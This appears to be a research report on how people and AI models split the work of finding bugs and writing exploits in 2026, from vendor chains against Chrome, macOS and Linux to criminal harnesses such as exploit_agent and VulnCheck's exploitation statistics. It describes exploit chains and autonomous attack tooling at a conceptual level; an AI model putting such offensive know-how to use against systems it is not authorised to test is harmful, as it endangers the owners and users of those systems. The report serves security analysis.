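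Theori does not report scanning the same code without the hint, so there is no way to tell whether Xint Code would have found the bug anyway. Theori, which sells the tool, says it is made for this arrangement, in which a researcher identifies the part of a system an attacker can reach and the tool analyses it. In *A New Paradigm for Vulnerability Analysis in Human-AI Collaboration*, the Chinese security company Antiy says this combination is better to study than Anthropic's work with Mythos Preview, because Theori disclosed more about how it found the bug.

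Theori was less open about the exploit. Im published a 732-byte script that gave an ordinary user full control on all four versions of Linux the company tested, but did not say whether a person or a model wrote it, and the bug's website does not include this information. CyberScoop's *‘Copy Fail’ is a real Linux security crisis wrapped in AI slop* quotes Caitlin Condon of the security company VulnCheck, who called the script "the original AI PoC". Tim Becker of Theori told CyberScoop that the company had used AI to help write the website and the blog post, and that staff had checked everything, but he did not address who wrote the exploit. Condon may have known more, or she may have judged the script by the writing around it. Because the author is unknown, Copy Fail should not count as a case of either a model or a person writing the exploit.

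The question matters less here than for most kernel bugs, because much of the usual work of weaponization was unnecessary. An exploit for Copy Fail does not depend on timing or on knowing where the kernel sits in memory, and the bug immediately gives the attacker a very strong primitive. People had also exploited a similar bug, Dirty Pipe, in 2022. The exploit also served as the oracle that logic bugs usually lack, because anyone can see whether an ordinary user has gained full control of a machine.

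Theori reported the bug on 23 March and published the exploit on 29 April, after the major Linux distributions had issued patches. Hundreds more exploits appeared within five days. Condon told CyberScoop that most seemed to be AI-made copies with new colours or banners, and that many others were translations of the original script into other programming languages. Their number shows how easily people could copy a short exploit with AI, but it is not evidence that they could have written the original.

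### Getting past Apple's memory protection

Calif's exploit for macOS faced much stronger defences. Apple's newest chips include Memory Integrity Enforcement, which Apple spent five years developing. It relies on memory tagging, in which the chip labels each block of memory and checks that any pointer used to access the block carries the same label. When a program releases the block, its label changes, so an old pointer no longer matches and the chip stops the program before it can use the memory. Many use-after-frees and buffer overflows that would once have given an attacker a primitive now only cause a crash.

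According to TechRadar, Calif was one of a handful of companies Anthropic allowed to use Mythos Preview in April 2026. Calif had been studying how AI could help write exploits that work despite memory tagging, and says it found the way into macOS by accident. Bruce Dang found the bugs on 25 April. Dion Blazakis joined the company two days later, and Josh Maine built the tools. By 1 May, the team had a working exploit that combined two vulnerabilities and gave an ordinary user full control of a Mac with Apple's M5 chip and the new protection switched on.

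Calif is slightly inconsistent about who found the bugs. It credits Dang in its timeline but later says Mythos Preview discovered them quickly because they belonged to known bug classes. Both accounts are probably fair if Dang was running the model, which Calif says "helped identify the bugs" and assisted throughout exploit development.

The researchers' main contribution was getting past the new protection. Calif writes that Mythos Preview can attack nearly any problem of a type it has learned, but that Memory Integrity Enforcement was new and "autonomously bypassing it can be tricky". The company credits human expertise with overcoming this difficulty. In May it was withholding the technical details until Apple had fixed the bugs, so its account does not separate the team's ideas from the model's. Calif also does not mention whether Mythos Preview tried to bypass the protection alone. Its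 judgement that this would be hard deserves some weight because its researchers had watched the model work, but they had not set up a test of that judgement.

Other projects at Calif make it more likely that the defences were the reason. In its post on the Ladybird browser, Calif says that Claude found the bug and wrote the exploit on its own, "as usual for this series", which covers many less protected programs. Calif reports that a single prompt led to a working exploit for one of them, a version of the mail server qmail, in 101 minutes. Even the FreeBSD exploit that Calif's researcher had steered in March took only about eight hours. The macOS exploit took six days and at least three named people, although the company had a stronger model by then. The projects differed in many other ways too, but Calif evidently needed more human work on the harder target.

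Calif wanted to see what experts and the best models could do together, and considered one week remarkably fast. It did not try the same job with experts alone, so the time saved is unknown. According to iClarified (2026), Michał Zalewski, a former Google security researcher who reviewed the work, thought the result was significant because macOS is one of the hardest targets. He also believed that people could do meaningful vulnerability research with these tools, even if some of the excitement about Mythos was overblown.

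Some reports connect the exploit with CVE-2026-28952, a macOS kernel bug for which Apple credited Calif with Claude and Anthropic Research. The credit confirms that people and a model worked together on that bug, but not who did which step. Calif's account of the exploit does not mention the CVE number, and Private DevOps, which describes Apple's credit, avoids equating the bug with the exploit. The exploit used more than one bug. *Calif MIE, Part I*, which describes a later attempt to repeat the work with a different model, lists a type confusion and an information leak. CVE-2026-28952 may be one of the two, but Apple's credit does not establish that.

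### Writing most of the exploit by hand

Lee Jia Jie, an intern at the Singapore security firm STAR Labs, did much more of the exploitation himself. Before the TyphoonPwn contest in May 2026, he used AI to look for new bugs in the Linux kernel and found a use-after-free in the code that schedules network traffic. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched*, the internship was his first work on the Linux kernel.

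In *When AI Makes 0-Days Feel Like N-Days*, published by STAR Labs in July 2026, Lee Jia Jie lists three uses of AI: finding the bug, writing a proof of concept that triggered the kernel's memory-error detector, and improving the race condition. Like the logoff bug that o3 found, this race condition depends on precise timing. The attacker has to get new data into the released memory before another operation finishes looking it up.

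Hitting this moment took more than 15 minutes at first, and about five seconds after he reorganised how the exploit triggered the bug. It is unclear how much of that gain came from AI. He says AI helped with the race condition, but he describes the individual changes as his own work, and at least one of them was a published technique.

He describes the rest of the exploit as his own work too. His first version used a method that had to be adjusted for each machine and proved unreliable, so he replaced it with a simpler one that suited the contest's system. The new version took control as planned but then crashed the kernel. Diagnosing failures like these was the slow part of weaponization. He traced the crash to a mistake in how he had arranged the exploit's memory, and corrected it.

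To check the result, Lee Jia Jie ran the exploit ten times in a row on a laptop with a processor similar to the contest machine's. Every run succeeded, taking between 9 and 111 seconds. He suspected that the slower runs were due to the laptop overheating. A less reliable exploit could plausibly have passed the same test. If runs are independent, an exploit that works 74% of the time has about a 5% chance of succeeding ten times in a row. He would have had three attempts at the contest, and even that exploit would have had about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

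He never got to demonstrate it. The organisers drew lots for the order, which put him eighth of eleven, and closed the category after three others had won. A few days later he learned that KyleBot, an AI system, had reported the same bug two days before the contest. He was not very surprised, because his own AI search had found it without much extra context. The bug had been in the kernel for two or three years before at least two searchers found it within a short time of each other. Under those conditions, it is difficult to be the first to report a bug, even for someone who can write the exploit.

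Linux Magazine's *AI Helped Develop a Linux Exploit* repeats Lee Jia Jie's assessment that AI let him work faster but was "still lacking in reasoning ability". He found his judgement crucial, especially for the final adjustments. He admitted that he had cared more about finishing quickly than understanding every part, and later wished he had spent more time studying how the kernel works. He thought such knowledge helps a researcher find ideas that AI overlooks.

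His experience is good evidence about the tools he used, which he does not name. It is weaker evidence about whether a model could have written the exploit, because he does not describe giving one the bug and asking for a complete attack. In Anthropic's April test, Mythos Preview had already exploited many known kernel bugs without help. An intern without access to such a model had little choice but to do more of the work himself.

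### Checking the agents at every stage

Quarkslab, a French security company, built a role for the researcher into its tool. Lair (2026) observes in *From AI Agents to RCE* that researchers spend most of their day reading code. Noticing that something looks wrong takes seconds, but getting to that point can take days. Quarkslab wanted agents to do most of the reading so that researchers could spend more of their time on suspicious code.

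Lair describes a harness with five stages. It first builds a map of the program that agents can query, and divides the code into pieces. The agents then analyse those pieces, triage possible bugs and write proofs of concept. The fourth stage looks for ways to chain the confirmed bugs, and the fifth is exploitation. An ordinary program that gives the same answer each time does part of the analysis, so the agents need not rely entirely on their own reading of the code.

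A researcher directs the investigation, checks the agents' work at each important step and decides which leads deserve more time. Quarkslab tried the harness on FreeRDP, an open-source program for using another computer remotely. The harness found two vulnerabilities that the team could chain to run code on the user's own computer.

If a harness triages bugs before trying to chain them, it may throw away a bug that looks minor but would provide the information leak another exploit needs. Discarding every weak-looking bug may leave the chaining stage with nothing useful to combine.

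Quarkslab had "no intention of running unattended", so its use of a researcher does not show that the agents would have failed alone. Lair argues that when a tool makes every decision, its user cannot easily tell whether the conclusion is true and has to repeat much of the work. Checking each stage can also save the researcher time. Lair gives the example of curl, where the share of reports that turned out to be real vulnerabilities fell from above 15% to below 5%. Many of the bad reports cited real functions and described plausible attacks, so volunteers had to investigate them before rejecting them.

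The argument is strongest for triage, where a convincing explanation can easily be wrong. It is weaker for a finished exploit, since an automatic test can confirm that code ran even if nobody follows the reasoning. A researcher may still need to understand the attack to write a useful report or judge whether it would work elsewhere. Calif expressed a similar view in August, using "You can outsource the hacking, but not the understanding" as the subtitle of a post about WordPress.

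### From writing exploits to directing them

By this period, much of the human work had moved from writing exploits to directing models. In the cases from 2024 and early 2025, nobody reported asking the model for an exploit, so a person who wanted one would have had to write it. By April 2026, Pedhapati could give a known bug to a public model and spend his time choosing the target and correcting mistakes. At Calif and Quarkslab, AI also took part in exploitation, while people decided what to pursue and checked the results.

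How much people did in the five accounts depended on the target, the model they could use and what they chose to hand over, as well as on the date, so the accounts do not form a steady progression. Lee Jia Jie wrote most of his exploit about a month after Hacktron had finished, yet his account comes closest to a model finding the bug and a person exploiting it, though AI helped with the race condition. Calif's researchers had a stronger model than Pedhapati, but probably contributed more technical ideas because they were attacking a newer and better defence.

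Directing the models still took expertise. Taeyang Lee could write his one-sentence hint because he had studied that part of the kernel before. Pedhapati had to recognise a dead end in an exploit he was not writing. Paganini reports that Pedhapati told readers one expert could now manage several such projects at once. At 20 hours a week for each, a person with a normal working week could supervise two. That would make a skilled researcher more productive, but it would not let someone without those skills do the same job.

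All five firms published projects that worked, and each benefits from appearing good at this kind of research. Nobody has counted the projects in which an expert spent a week directing a model and got no exploit. The accounts are therefore better evidence of how people divided the work with models in successful projects than of how often such projects succeed.

| Project | Who chose the target | Who found the bug | Who wrote the exploit | Who joined the parts | Who checked the result |
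|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacktron, Discord's copy of Chrome | Pedhapati | Already public; Pedhapati chose the bugs | Claude Opus 4.6, with about 20 hours of help | Claude, guided by Pedhapati | Pedhapati, using a debugger and a calculator test |
| Theori, Copy Fail in Linux | Taeyang Lee and colleagues | Xint Code, following Taeyang Lee's idea | Not disclosed | One bug was enough | Theori, on four versions of Linux |
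| Calif, macOS on the M5 chip | Calif's team, partly by accident | Bruce Dang with Mythos Preview | Calif's team with Mythos Preview | Calif's team with Mythos Preview; exact shares not given | Calif's team |
| STAR Labs, Linux network code | Lee Jia Jie, for a contest | AI, used by Lee Jia Jie | Lee Jia Jie, with AI help on the race condition | Lee Jia Jie | Lee Jia Jie, in ten runs |
| Quarkslab, FreeRDP | Quarkslab's team | Agents, with a researcher validating | Exploitation stage of the workflow, guided by a researcher | Chaining stage of the workflow, guided by a researcher | A researcher, at each important step |

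## August to October 2026: complete browser and operating-system chains

A complete attack on Chrome has to get through two nested sandboxes, so it usually takes more than the one or two bugs that were enough against Discord, Linux and macOS. In August 2026, XBOW built one from three previously unknown bugs, with a researcher directing AI agents. In October, Anthropic described five exploits that it said an unreleased model had built with little human help.

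### Three bugs through two sandboxes

XBOW's agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model. Dolan-Gavitt, the researcher who worked with the agents, says the project ran from Sunday 2 August to Friday 7 August. The finished chain attacked Chrome on Windows. Loading a malicious page opened the computer's calculator, without a further click or a download.

The chain started with a bug in one of V8's compilers, which let the page read and write memory only inside V8's sandbox. The second bug was in the code that decodes animated WebP images. That code relied on data that V8's sandbox does not protect, and the bug allowed one write to memory outside that sandbox. The last bug was in Crashpad, the program that handles Chrome's crashes. Crashpad runs outside Chrome's outer sandbox, so taking it over let the attacker run code on the computer itself.

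An attacker can do little with a single write to memory. 中央社's *XBOW因發現影響十億使用者的漏洞而獲獎* (2026), a Chinese translation of XBOW's press release, quotes the company's founder, Oege de Moor, as saying that separate and even minor bugs can now form a dangerous attack when combined. According to the release, the flaws affected about a billion people who used Chrome on Windows. XBOW's video shows the attack on Chrome Beta, the pre-release version, so the video alone does not establish that the attack would have worked on the version most people had.

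Google paid XBOW $250,000, the most it offers for a single report. It was the first full-chain reward of that size under rules Google introduced in April.

XBOW split the exploit work into parallel campaigns instead of giving it all to one agent. The campaigns covered a broad search for vulnerabilities, memory bugs in V8, escapes from the inner sandbox, escapes from the outer sandbox, and joining the parts. The agents searched Chrome's source code, tested ideas, built proofs of concept and drafted the stages of the exploit. People chose the targets, supplied context, challenged the agents' results, redirected searches and decided which parts to join.

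Dividing the work into campaigns was itself a large human contribution, because it gave each agent a much narrower problem than attacking all of Chrome. But XBOW also chose this method for speed and flexibility, so the choice is not evidence that a single agent would have failed.

GPT-5.6 Sol could probably have built some of the stages with very little help. In July, Mohan Pedhapati of Hacktron repeated his April experiment with newer models. Hacktron's *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit* describes Sol Ultra, the strongest version he tried, completing an exploit for the renderer of a recent Chrome with "limited nudges". It delegated work to other agents, kept going after the harness compressed its earlier work, and checked its assumptions. Opus 4.6 had been weak at these things, and Pedhapati had spent 20 hours making up for it. An attacker with a renderer exploit must still escape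 the outer sandbox, which XBOW worked on in a separate campaign.

"Publicly available" may also mislead, because OpenAI places fewer restrictions on approved security researchers than on ordinary users. In one example in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, GPT-5.6 Sol refused to write a tool that bypassed a Mac's password store, both with the ordinary safeguards and at an access level for approved users. Only a specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, wrote it. XBOW's press release names the model it used but not its level of access, so somebody with an ordinary account might not have got the same results.

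### Replacing a part of the chain

XBOW designed the chain so that each stage only had to give the next a specific capability. For example, if the V8 stage provides the ability to read and write memory inside the inner sandbox, the next stage does not depend on which V8 bug was used. The team also prepared backup routes.

This saved one version of the chain. The Hacker News reports that Google already knew about one of the bugs in it. XBOW replaced that part without having to rebuild the rest.

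Such collisions were quite likely in 2026, because Google was searching the same code with its own agents. According to TweakTown, a technology news site, the two versions of Chrome released in June together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. Google could easily fix a bug that a researcher had found that summer before the researcher finished an exploit for it.

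Suppose, for illustration, that a chain uses three bugs and Google has a one in five chance of already knowing any given bug, independently of the others. Without backups, the chain survives with probability 0.8³, or about 51%. If every stage has one backup, a stage fails only when Google knows both bugs, so the chain survives with probability (1 − 0.2²)³, or about 88%.

Human exploit developers could always have built chains this way, but each backup means finding another bug and writing another exploit stage, which is hard to justify when one stage takes a skilled person weeks. Agents that draft stages in parallel make backups practical. People still chose the components of XBOW's chain, so they probably decided on the swap too, using parts the agents had helped prepare.

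### What the six days leave out

Dolan-Gavitt wrote that before language models, a full Chrome chain would have taken a team of four about six to nine months. At 21 working days a month, that is 504 to 756 person-days, roughly 84 to 126 times the six days one researcher spent working with his agents.

This compares a whole project with the last week of a longer one. XBOW set itself the challenge at a staff meeting in January, and its first full Chrome chain took two months. If one person built both chains, the work took about 2.3 person-months in total, and the saving falls to a factor of 10 to 16. If four people worked full-time on the first chain, the saving is only a factor of about three or four. Neither estimate includes the company's other preparation between January and August.

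Six days is the better guide to how soon XBOW could build another chain, because it could reuse its tools and what its staff had learnt. But a human team would also get faster with practice, and the estimate of six to nine months does not distinguish between a team's first chain and its fifth. That estimate is also an expert's judgement, not a measurement.

Calif's researchers found their first bug in March 2026, started on their Chrome chain in April and had a reliable exploit by the first week of June. They worked on it part-time, used five vulnerabilities, and did most of the work with Gemini, Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Google paid them $117,000 in total. Their chain ended in Chrome's graphics process rather than the crash handler, so the job was not the same as XBOW's. Still, two firms with AI help had each taken two or three months to build a chain before XBOW built one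 in six days. A better model and more practice probably each explain part of the drop in time.

A person could also still build a browser chain without AI. *The Last Proof of Human Craft* (Tsai, 2026) describes a handmade chain against Microsoft Edge, which is based on the same Chromium code as Chrome. The chain won $175,000 at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin in May. Tsai, a researcher at the security firm DEVCORE, counts five bugs and two Windows features in it, while the contest's organisers counted four bugs. All of them were logic bugs, which are harder for agents to confirm. The chain was not typical, as it later won a Pwnie Award from the security community, but it suggests that building a browser chain does not require a team of four.

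Dolan-Gavitt calculated from the agents' saved logs that XBOW's chain cost roughly $40,000 in API charges over the six days. That figure excludes salaries, the first chain and the earlier preparation. It is less than a sixth of the reward, but more than 17 times the model charges for Pedhapati's Discord exploit in April, when he started from public bugs and had no outer sandbox to escape.

### Five exploits by an unreleased model

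Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude*, published on 27 October 2026, describes exploits for five products. Anthropic calls the model behind them an "unreleased, internal research model" and does not name it. The company built the exploits in its laboratory and reported the flaws to the vendors before publishing.

The conditions and fixes below come from The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026).

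| Target | What the exploit does | What it needs | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome on a Mac | Runs code outside the browser's sandboxes | The user opens a malicious page | Chrome 156, 20 October |
| Safari | Lets one website read data from others where the user is signed in | The user visits a malicious page | iOS and iPadOS 26.5.2, 29 June |
| Android | Copies photos and other data from a locked phone | The attacker has the phone and connects to it by USB | Fixed, according to Anthropic; no public record found |
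| Windows | Crashes a server, and keeps it down if repeated | The server answers requests over HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's main protocol | April 2026 |
| Linux | Takes full control of a server over the network | A program on the server accepts multipath TCP connections | 15 October |

The five exploits differ greatly in what they achieve. Only the Chrome and Linux exploits run an attacker's code on the machine. The Windows exploit takes a server offline, which can cost its owner a lot of money, but it does not give the attacker access. The Android exploit does not work remotely. According to Ticong, it extracted files from a locked Google Pixel 9 in Anthropic's test.

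The Chrome chain, which most resembles XBOW's, used four flaws. A malicious page first corrupted memory in V8, then used a second flaw to escape the inner sandbox and take control of the renderer. The third flaw was a race condition in CacheStorage, a feature that keeps copies of web content. It let the attack read memory and learn the memory layout of the central browser process. With that information, the attack could exploit a use-after-free in FedCM, Chrome's sign-in feature, and run code outside the outer sandbox.

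The memory leak revealed which memory locations the chain had to target, as a leaked kernel address does in an attack on Linux. The chain worked on an ordinary copy of Chrome on a Mac and opened the calculator within seconds of the page loading.

In March, Anthropic wrote that Claude was not yet producing full chains. By April, it had reported a browser exploit by Mythos Preview that combined four vulnerabilities and escaped two sandboxes, but it withheld the details at the time. Anthropic had therefore claimed a chain of this kind before October, but outsiders can compare much more of the October chain with the browser maker's own records.

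Anthropic also says it reported 62 critical or high-severity Chrome vulnerabilities that Google had fixed by version 156, including 13 sandbox escapes. These are reported vulnerabilities, not finished exploits, and the published chain needed only four flaws. But someone with 13 escapes can build a chain more easily, because they can pick the one that fits the rest of the attack or replace one that Google fixes, as XBOW did with its backup.

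### Remote Linux, six months later

The Linux exploit matters most for judging what models cannot do, because Mythos Preview had tried and failed to produce a remote Linux exploit in April. The new one gives an attacker full control of a server without a login or any action by a user. It works only on servers running a program that accepts connections over multipath TCP, which lets one connection use several network routes.

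Carlini and colleagues had attributed the April failure to the kernel's layers of defence. Those defences evidently did not stop every model from exploiting the kernel remotely, but a single success doesn't show how often the unreleased model would succeed. It may have found an unusually favourable bug, as Mythos Preview did when it took over FreeBSD.

It is also hard to say how quickly this ability arrived. Microsoft patched the Windows flaw in April, so if the unreleased model found it, Anthropic must have been using that model by then, around the time of the report on Mythos Preview's failure. The two announcements came six months apart, but the models may have been much closer in age. Anthropic may also have needed those months to search for a suitable bug, write the exploit or wait for a patch.

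### What "little human involvement" could mean

Anthropic says the exploits needed only "initial prompting" and "little human involvement". The Hacker News points out that the company does not break down what people did at each step, so readers cannot check how much of each chain the model built alone.

This description could fit very different projects. Someone might have asked the model for an attack on Chrome and come back to a finished chain. Or the model might have searched for months while staff looked through its confirmed bugs, picked four that fitted together and asked it to join them. People would have spent little time compared with the model in either case, but in the second they would have done much the same job as XBOW's researchers, and the chain would count as human-directed rather than autonomous. The 62 reported vulnerabilities would have given staff plenty to choose from,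 but they aren't evidence that staff made the selection.

The amount of human help is a poor measure of its importance. Taeyang Lee gave Theori's tool a short hint, and the expert briefly suggested the idea that got Bajaj and colleagues' agent past a kernel check. Each contribution may have decided the outcome, yet a company could truthfully describe either case as involving little human help.

The step at which people intervened matters more for understanding the division of labour between people and models than how much they intervened in total. If Anthropic's staff only restarted failed runs, better software could probably take over their part. If they showed the model how to get past a sandbox, exploit development still depended on human expertise at its hardest point. If they only checked the finished attack, they were involved because the company wanted to be sure of its results, and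 the model may not have needed them.

More detailed records, like the prompts that Calif published from its FreeBSD project, could settle this. For the five October exploits, an equivalent record would include the first prompts, the number of runs, and every later instruction and when it was given. The number of runs matters because a person who starts a thousand runs and keeps the best one has also made a choice, even if they give no further instructions.

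XBOW was more open, but its account has a similar gap. It separates the tasks people did from those agents did, but doesn't show how often a researcher redirected a search or how good the agents' drafts were. The saved logs that Dolan-Gavitt used to calculate the cost would presumably show some of this. He planned to present the chronology at a conference at the end of October.

The companies also describe the researcher's role differently. In a press release carried by 中央社, XBOW called its reward the first of its kind for an autonomous security platform, but also described a researcher working with the agents. Clint Gibler of OpenAI gave the leading role to the researcher, who he said had used OpenAI's models to find the bugs. Dolan-Gavitt's technical account refers to "researchers" in the plural. If several people helped during the six days, the project took more than six person-days, and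 the saving was smaller than the headline suggests.

None of these descriptions covers all the human work around an exploit. Anthropic wrote in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (8 October 2026) that its human capacity to check findings was still the bottleneck. A model can therefore write an exploit almost alone while the company's staff struggle to keep up with checking what it finds.

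### What patches, payments and credits confirm

The best outside evidence that XBOW's chain worked is that Google paid its top reward for it. According to XBOW's press release, Google's engineers reproduced the exploits before fixing the bugs. Google's release notes also credit Dolan-Gavitt with two of the three vulnerabilities, which Google fixed on 25 August and 3 September. The Hacker News could not confirm a public identifier for the WebP bug, because XBOW's press release had listed the V8 bug's identifier for it.

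Patches are weaker evidence than that payment, because a vendor can fix four bugs without seeing an attack that joins them. A patch confirms that a flaw existed and that the vendor thought it worth fixing, and its date gives the latest possible date of discovery. The evidence that Anthropic's model turned the flaws it found into working chains is mainly the company's own account.

The supporting evidence also varies among the five exploits. Apple and Google credit Anthropic and Claude for specific fixes. The public record of the Windows flaw does not name who found it, and The Hacker News found no public record of the Android fix.

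Even detailed credits do not establish how people and models divided the work. Google's release notes credit some of the Chrome flaws to "Xinyang Ge of Anthropic, assisted by Claude", which presents the person as the finder and the model as the assistant. Google had credited Big Sleep's second SQLite bug in the same way. Anthropic's own post, however, gives the model the main role and people a minor one. Credits like Google's identify who takes responsibility for a report, so a count of AI discoveries based on them would probably miss much of the models' work.

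## May to November 2026: who writes the exploits in real attacks

XBOW, Calif and Anthropic wanted credit for their exploits, so they explained at least roughly how people and models had shared the work. Attackers have no reason to do this, so outsiders learn about their methods mostly from the traces they leave, such as scripts, an unprotected server or requests to decoy machines. These can show that an attacker used a model, but rarely show where a person had to help.

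### A criminal zero-day with an invented severity score

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believed an attacker had developed with AI. Criminals working together had planned to use it against many targets at once. Google told the maker of the affected software about the flaw, and thinks it may have prevented the attack.

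The exploit was a Python script to bypass two-factor authentication, the extra check after a password, on a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web page. The attacker also needed a valid username and password. The flaw was a logic bug. The developer had written an exception into the check that relied on something unsafe to trust.

Google inferred the use of AI from the script itself, which had long, tutorial-like comments, detailed help menus, a tidy, textbook-like layout, and a severity score that a model had apparently made up. Google had "high confidence" that a model had helped find and weaponize the flaw, but did not think the model was Gemini.

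The comments and the invented score are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since someone who found it by hand could have asked a model for a script and received the same comments. Google adds that models are good at noticing where code contradicts its developer's intentions, which fuzzers generally miss. That makes an AI discovery plausible, but it applies to models in general, not to this script in particular.

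Writing this exploit was also far easier than attacking Chrome, because there were no memory protections to defeat and an attacker could test it by trying to log in. A 2026 model or a competent programmer could probably have written it alone. The criminals formed the partnership and planned the campaign, and they would also have needed to get the passwords.

### What attackers hand over to models

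Government-linked groups also used models to research vulnerabilities. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw APT45, a North Korean group, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and check proofs of concept. Google thought the group could not practically have managed such a large collection of exploits without AI. Another group told Gemini to act as a security expert and asked it to help find flaws in router software. In both cases, people decided what to study and used the model for much of the reading and checking.

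Some attackers also ran agents against deliberately vulnerable test systems. Google took this as a sign that the attackers wanted to make AI-written exploits more reliable before using them. Making exploits reliable had been the slow part of Lee Jia Jie's work.

SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* describes an intruder who broke into an organisation's cloud systems and then assembled a set of agents from an AI coding chatbot and written instructions. The agents collected thousands of login credentials in under six hours, handling errors and changing network addresses without an operator. They started work after the break-in, so the case offers little evidence about whether they could have written an exploit to get in.

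### Turning patches into exploits

In September 2026, Google had still not seen attackers use a fully autonomous attack system against real targets. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that this changed the next quarter, when Google found a harness called exploit_agent on a server exposed to the internet.

The harness uses several models, some from leading AI companies and some running locally. It compares the code of popular web applications before and after each patch announcement, looks for the flaw the patch fixed, drafts an exploit and runs it. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) quotes Google's statement that attackers had automated discovery and exploitation "without a human in the loop for the first time."

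Discovery is easier here than it was for Big Sleep or Mythos Preview, because somebody else has already found and fixed each flaw, and the patch shows which lines to read. Other people or their tools find the bug and a model writes the exploit, which is the reverse of the SQLite and ksmbd cases.

According to Riley, Google's explanation for the choice of n-days is that a patch gives the model a limited amount of code to study, which attackers may find more efficient than searching for zero-days. Mythos Preview had already exploited many known Linux bugs without help in April, so the ability was not new. Web applications are also often easier to attack than a kernel, because many of their flaws do not involve memory. The new development in November was that an attacker had used such a system.

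People still had to set it up and choose which applications it watched. Its configuration file has a comment with instructions to enter the access keys "right here, not in the chat." That sounds like a chatbot answering its user, so a model may also have helped write the harness. Another comment refers to exploit_agent as a "pilot", which suggests the operator was still testing it.

Google could see the software, its settings, the operator's other tools and data stolen from victims. The operator seemed most interested in French websites in media, entertainment and education. The stolen data does not show how well exploit_agent worked, because the operator may have got in using password-guessing scripts that were also on the server. Neither Markovic nor Riley reports how many of exploit_agent's exploits succeeded. The design shows that the harness could run without a person, but the operator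 may still have stepped in to fix it.

Other attackers were using open-source agent frameworks made for authorised security testing. On 13 November, the FBI warned that attackers had used one of them, ARTEX, since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare and other sectors. According to Markovic, these tools can find and exploit simple vulnerabilities and change tactics when an attempt fails. They also leave a lot of traces, which makes them easier to detect.

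Google said that attackers in these intrusions relied on stolen credentials and unpatched systems, as before, and that the agents made them faster. An attacker who can log in with a stolen password doesn't need a Chrome exploit chain, so many attackers have little reason to give a model the kind of work that XBOW did.

The speed matters most just after a disclosure. In late August, attackers combined two zero-days in PaperCut print servers. Riley reports that researchers, including some at the security firm Huntress, used models to produce working exploits within a day of the disclosure. Another campaign began four days after the disclosure and hit hundreds of organisations. Investigators believe the attackers behind it also relied on models for their exploits. But the first attackers had an exploit before anyone published the flaws, and it is not clear how they made it.

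### VulnCheck's 1% figure

In July, VulnCheck published figures that seemed to show a much smaller effect on real attacks. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) counted 1,061 vulnerabilities that people had found with the help of AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%.

Garrity combined his own list of vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic with a list from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative, which tracks AI-assisted discoveries. He then checked the combined list against VulnCheck's catalogue of vulnerabilities with evidence of real attacks and found 14 matches. VulnCheck had seen attackers use four of the 14 against its own decoys, which are real vulnerable machines. With only 14 cases, the underlying rate of exploitation could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%.

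For vulnerabilities in general, Garrity gives a rate of 1.4% in the first half of 2026 and concludes that AI-found bugs are no more likely to attract attackers than others. But the two rates measure different things. The 1.3% is the share of one group of bugs that attackers have used so far. The 1.4% is the 495 vulnerabilities newly known to be exploited in those six months, divided by the number published in the same period. About 30% of the 495 had been public for more than a year, according to the full version, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026).

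If 495 is 1.4% of the vulnerabilities published in the period, the total was about 35,000. Garrity found that attackers exploited roughly 200 of them, or about 0.6%, within 31 days of publication. That is less than half the rate for AI-found bugs, but some of the AI-found bugs had been public for longer than 31 days, so attackers had more time to exploit them. The figures therefore do not show that the rates are equal or that either group is more dangerous.

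The 1.3% also doesn't measure what models can exploit. People have exploited only a small share of the bugs that people found, which doesn't mean they couldn't have exploited the rest. Attackers will ignore a bug in software that few victims use or in code that outsiders cannot reach. Defenders found most of the bugs on lists like these and reported them privately, so many will have had a patch before attackers heard of them. Some attacks also go unnoticed. Garrity notes that exploitation often starts months or even years after disclosure, so others may come later.

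More importantly, the figure depends on who found the bug, regardless of who wrote the exploit. A bug that Claude found would count towards the 14 even if a criminal wrote the exploit by hand, while a flaw that a person found would not, even if exploit_agent attacked it with an exploit written by a model.

Garrity's other results are better evidence of whether models had sped up attackers by June. Attackers exploited about as many vulnerabilities within a month of publication as in 2024 and 2025, even though the number of published vulnerabilities had grown sharply. If models had made it easy for most attackers to weaponize vulnerabilities, the number exploited that quickly should probably have risen. But the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80. Garrity judged the effect of AI "real but modest", and thought wider access to the best models would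 help defenders more than attackers.

His data end before the cases that Google found in the autumn. According to Markovic, Google counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. One month is limited evidence, and the count does not show how many of the 22 a model helped to write. But the increase is a reason not to assume that attackers behaved the same way at the end of the year as in the first half.

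### The PHP flaws

In October 2026, researchers and attackers raced each other over two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. The flaws, which researchers called PHP2Shell, are memory bugs that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in.

A PHP developer was the first to notice signs of one of them, during a security audit in 2024. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the team had no demonstrated way to run code with it, and that work on a fix repeatedly stalled because every option had drawbacks. The lack of an exploit was part of the reason the bug survived for two more years.

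Ryan Austin of Calif started searching PHP for flaws on 30 July 2026, in an OpenAI-funded project. He used GPT-5.6 Sol and his own knowledge of old PHP bugs to guide the search, and Calif reported a working attack on 11 August. OpenAI reported the same underlying problem that day. Wiz, a Google-owned security company, found the flaws independently weeks later. Its researchers used Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-5.6 Sol and their own tool to develop exploits and adapt them to different targets, including WordPress.

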